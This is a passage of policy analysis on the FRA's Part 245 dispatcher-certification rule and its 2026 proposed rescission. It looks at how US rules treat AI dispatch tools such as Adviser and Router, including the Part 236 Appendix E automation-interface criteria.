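According to FreightWaves' *FRA proposes rules for certifying train dispatchers, signal employees*, the agency justified the rule partly by arguing that Positive Train Control had complicated the job while fewer dispatchers were covering larger territories. But Part 245 deals with automated tools only through the training and testing of dispatchers. A dispatcher who used Adviser would still need a certificate, and the railroad would have to teach dispatchers to use Adviser if safe dispatching depended on it. The rule sets no standard for Adviser's accuracy or for how many of its mistakes a dispatcher should catch. The railroad might revoke the certificate of a dispatcher who broke a safety rule after following bad advice, but Part 245 has no procedure for withdrawing the software.

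On 15 May 2026 the Federal Railroad Administration proposed to rescind the rule in response to petitions for reconsideration, and its *Certification of Dispatchers; Extension of Comment Period* (2026) gave the public until 13 August to comment. The agency does not appear to have issued a final decision as of early December, so Part 245 is still law. It has little practical effect, because the agency is not enforcing the deadlines and has paused its reviews of railroads' programs, according to PolicyRisk's *Railroad Regulators Backtrack* (2026).

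ASLRRA (2026), which represents smaller freight railroads, joined the AAR and two passenger-rail associations in supporting full repeal. The dispatchers' union, the American Train Dispatchers Association (2026), expressed concern about losing national minimum standards. Some legislators have asked the agency to keep the rule (Progressive Railroading, *Legislators ask FRA not to rescind dispatch, signaling certification requirements*).

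American law does regulate some of the tools. Appendix E to Part 236 of the same title contains interface criteria for computer-based signal and train control systems. Designers must give operators active tasks and information about what the automation is doing, to counter over-reliance and loss of situation awareness. These criteria are closer to what Laux and Ruschemeier find missing in Europe, because they cover the design of the work as well as the user's awareness. They might apply to Router as part of a safety-critical signal system, but probably not to Adviser, which only makes recommendations. If the agency repeals Part 245, dispatchers using Adviser will not need a certificate, but the general federal training rules for safety-related railroad staff will still apply to them.
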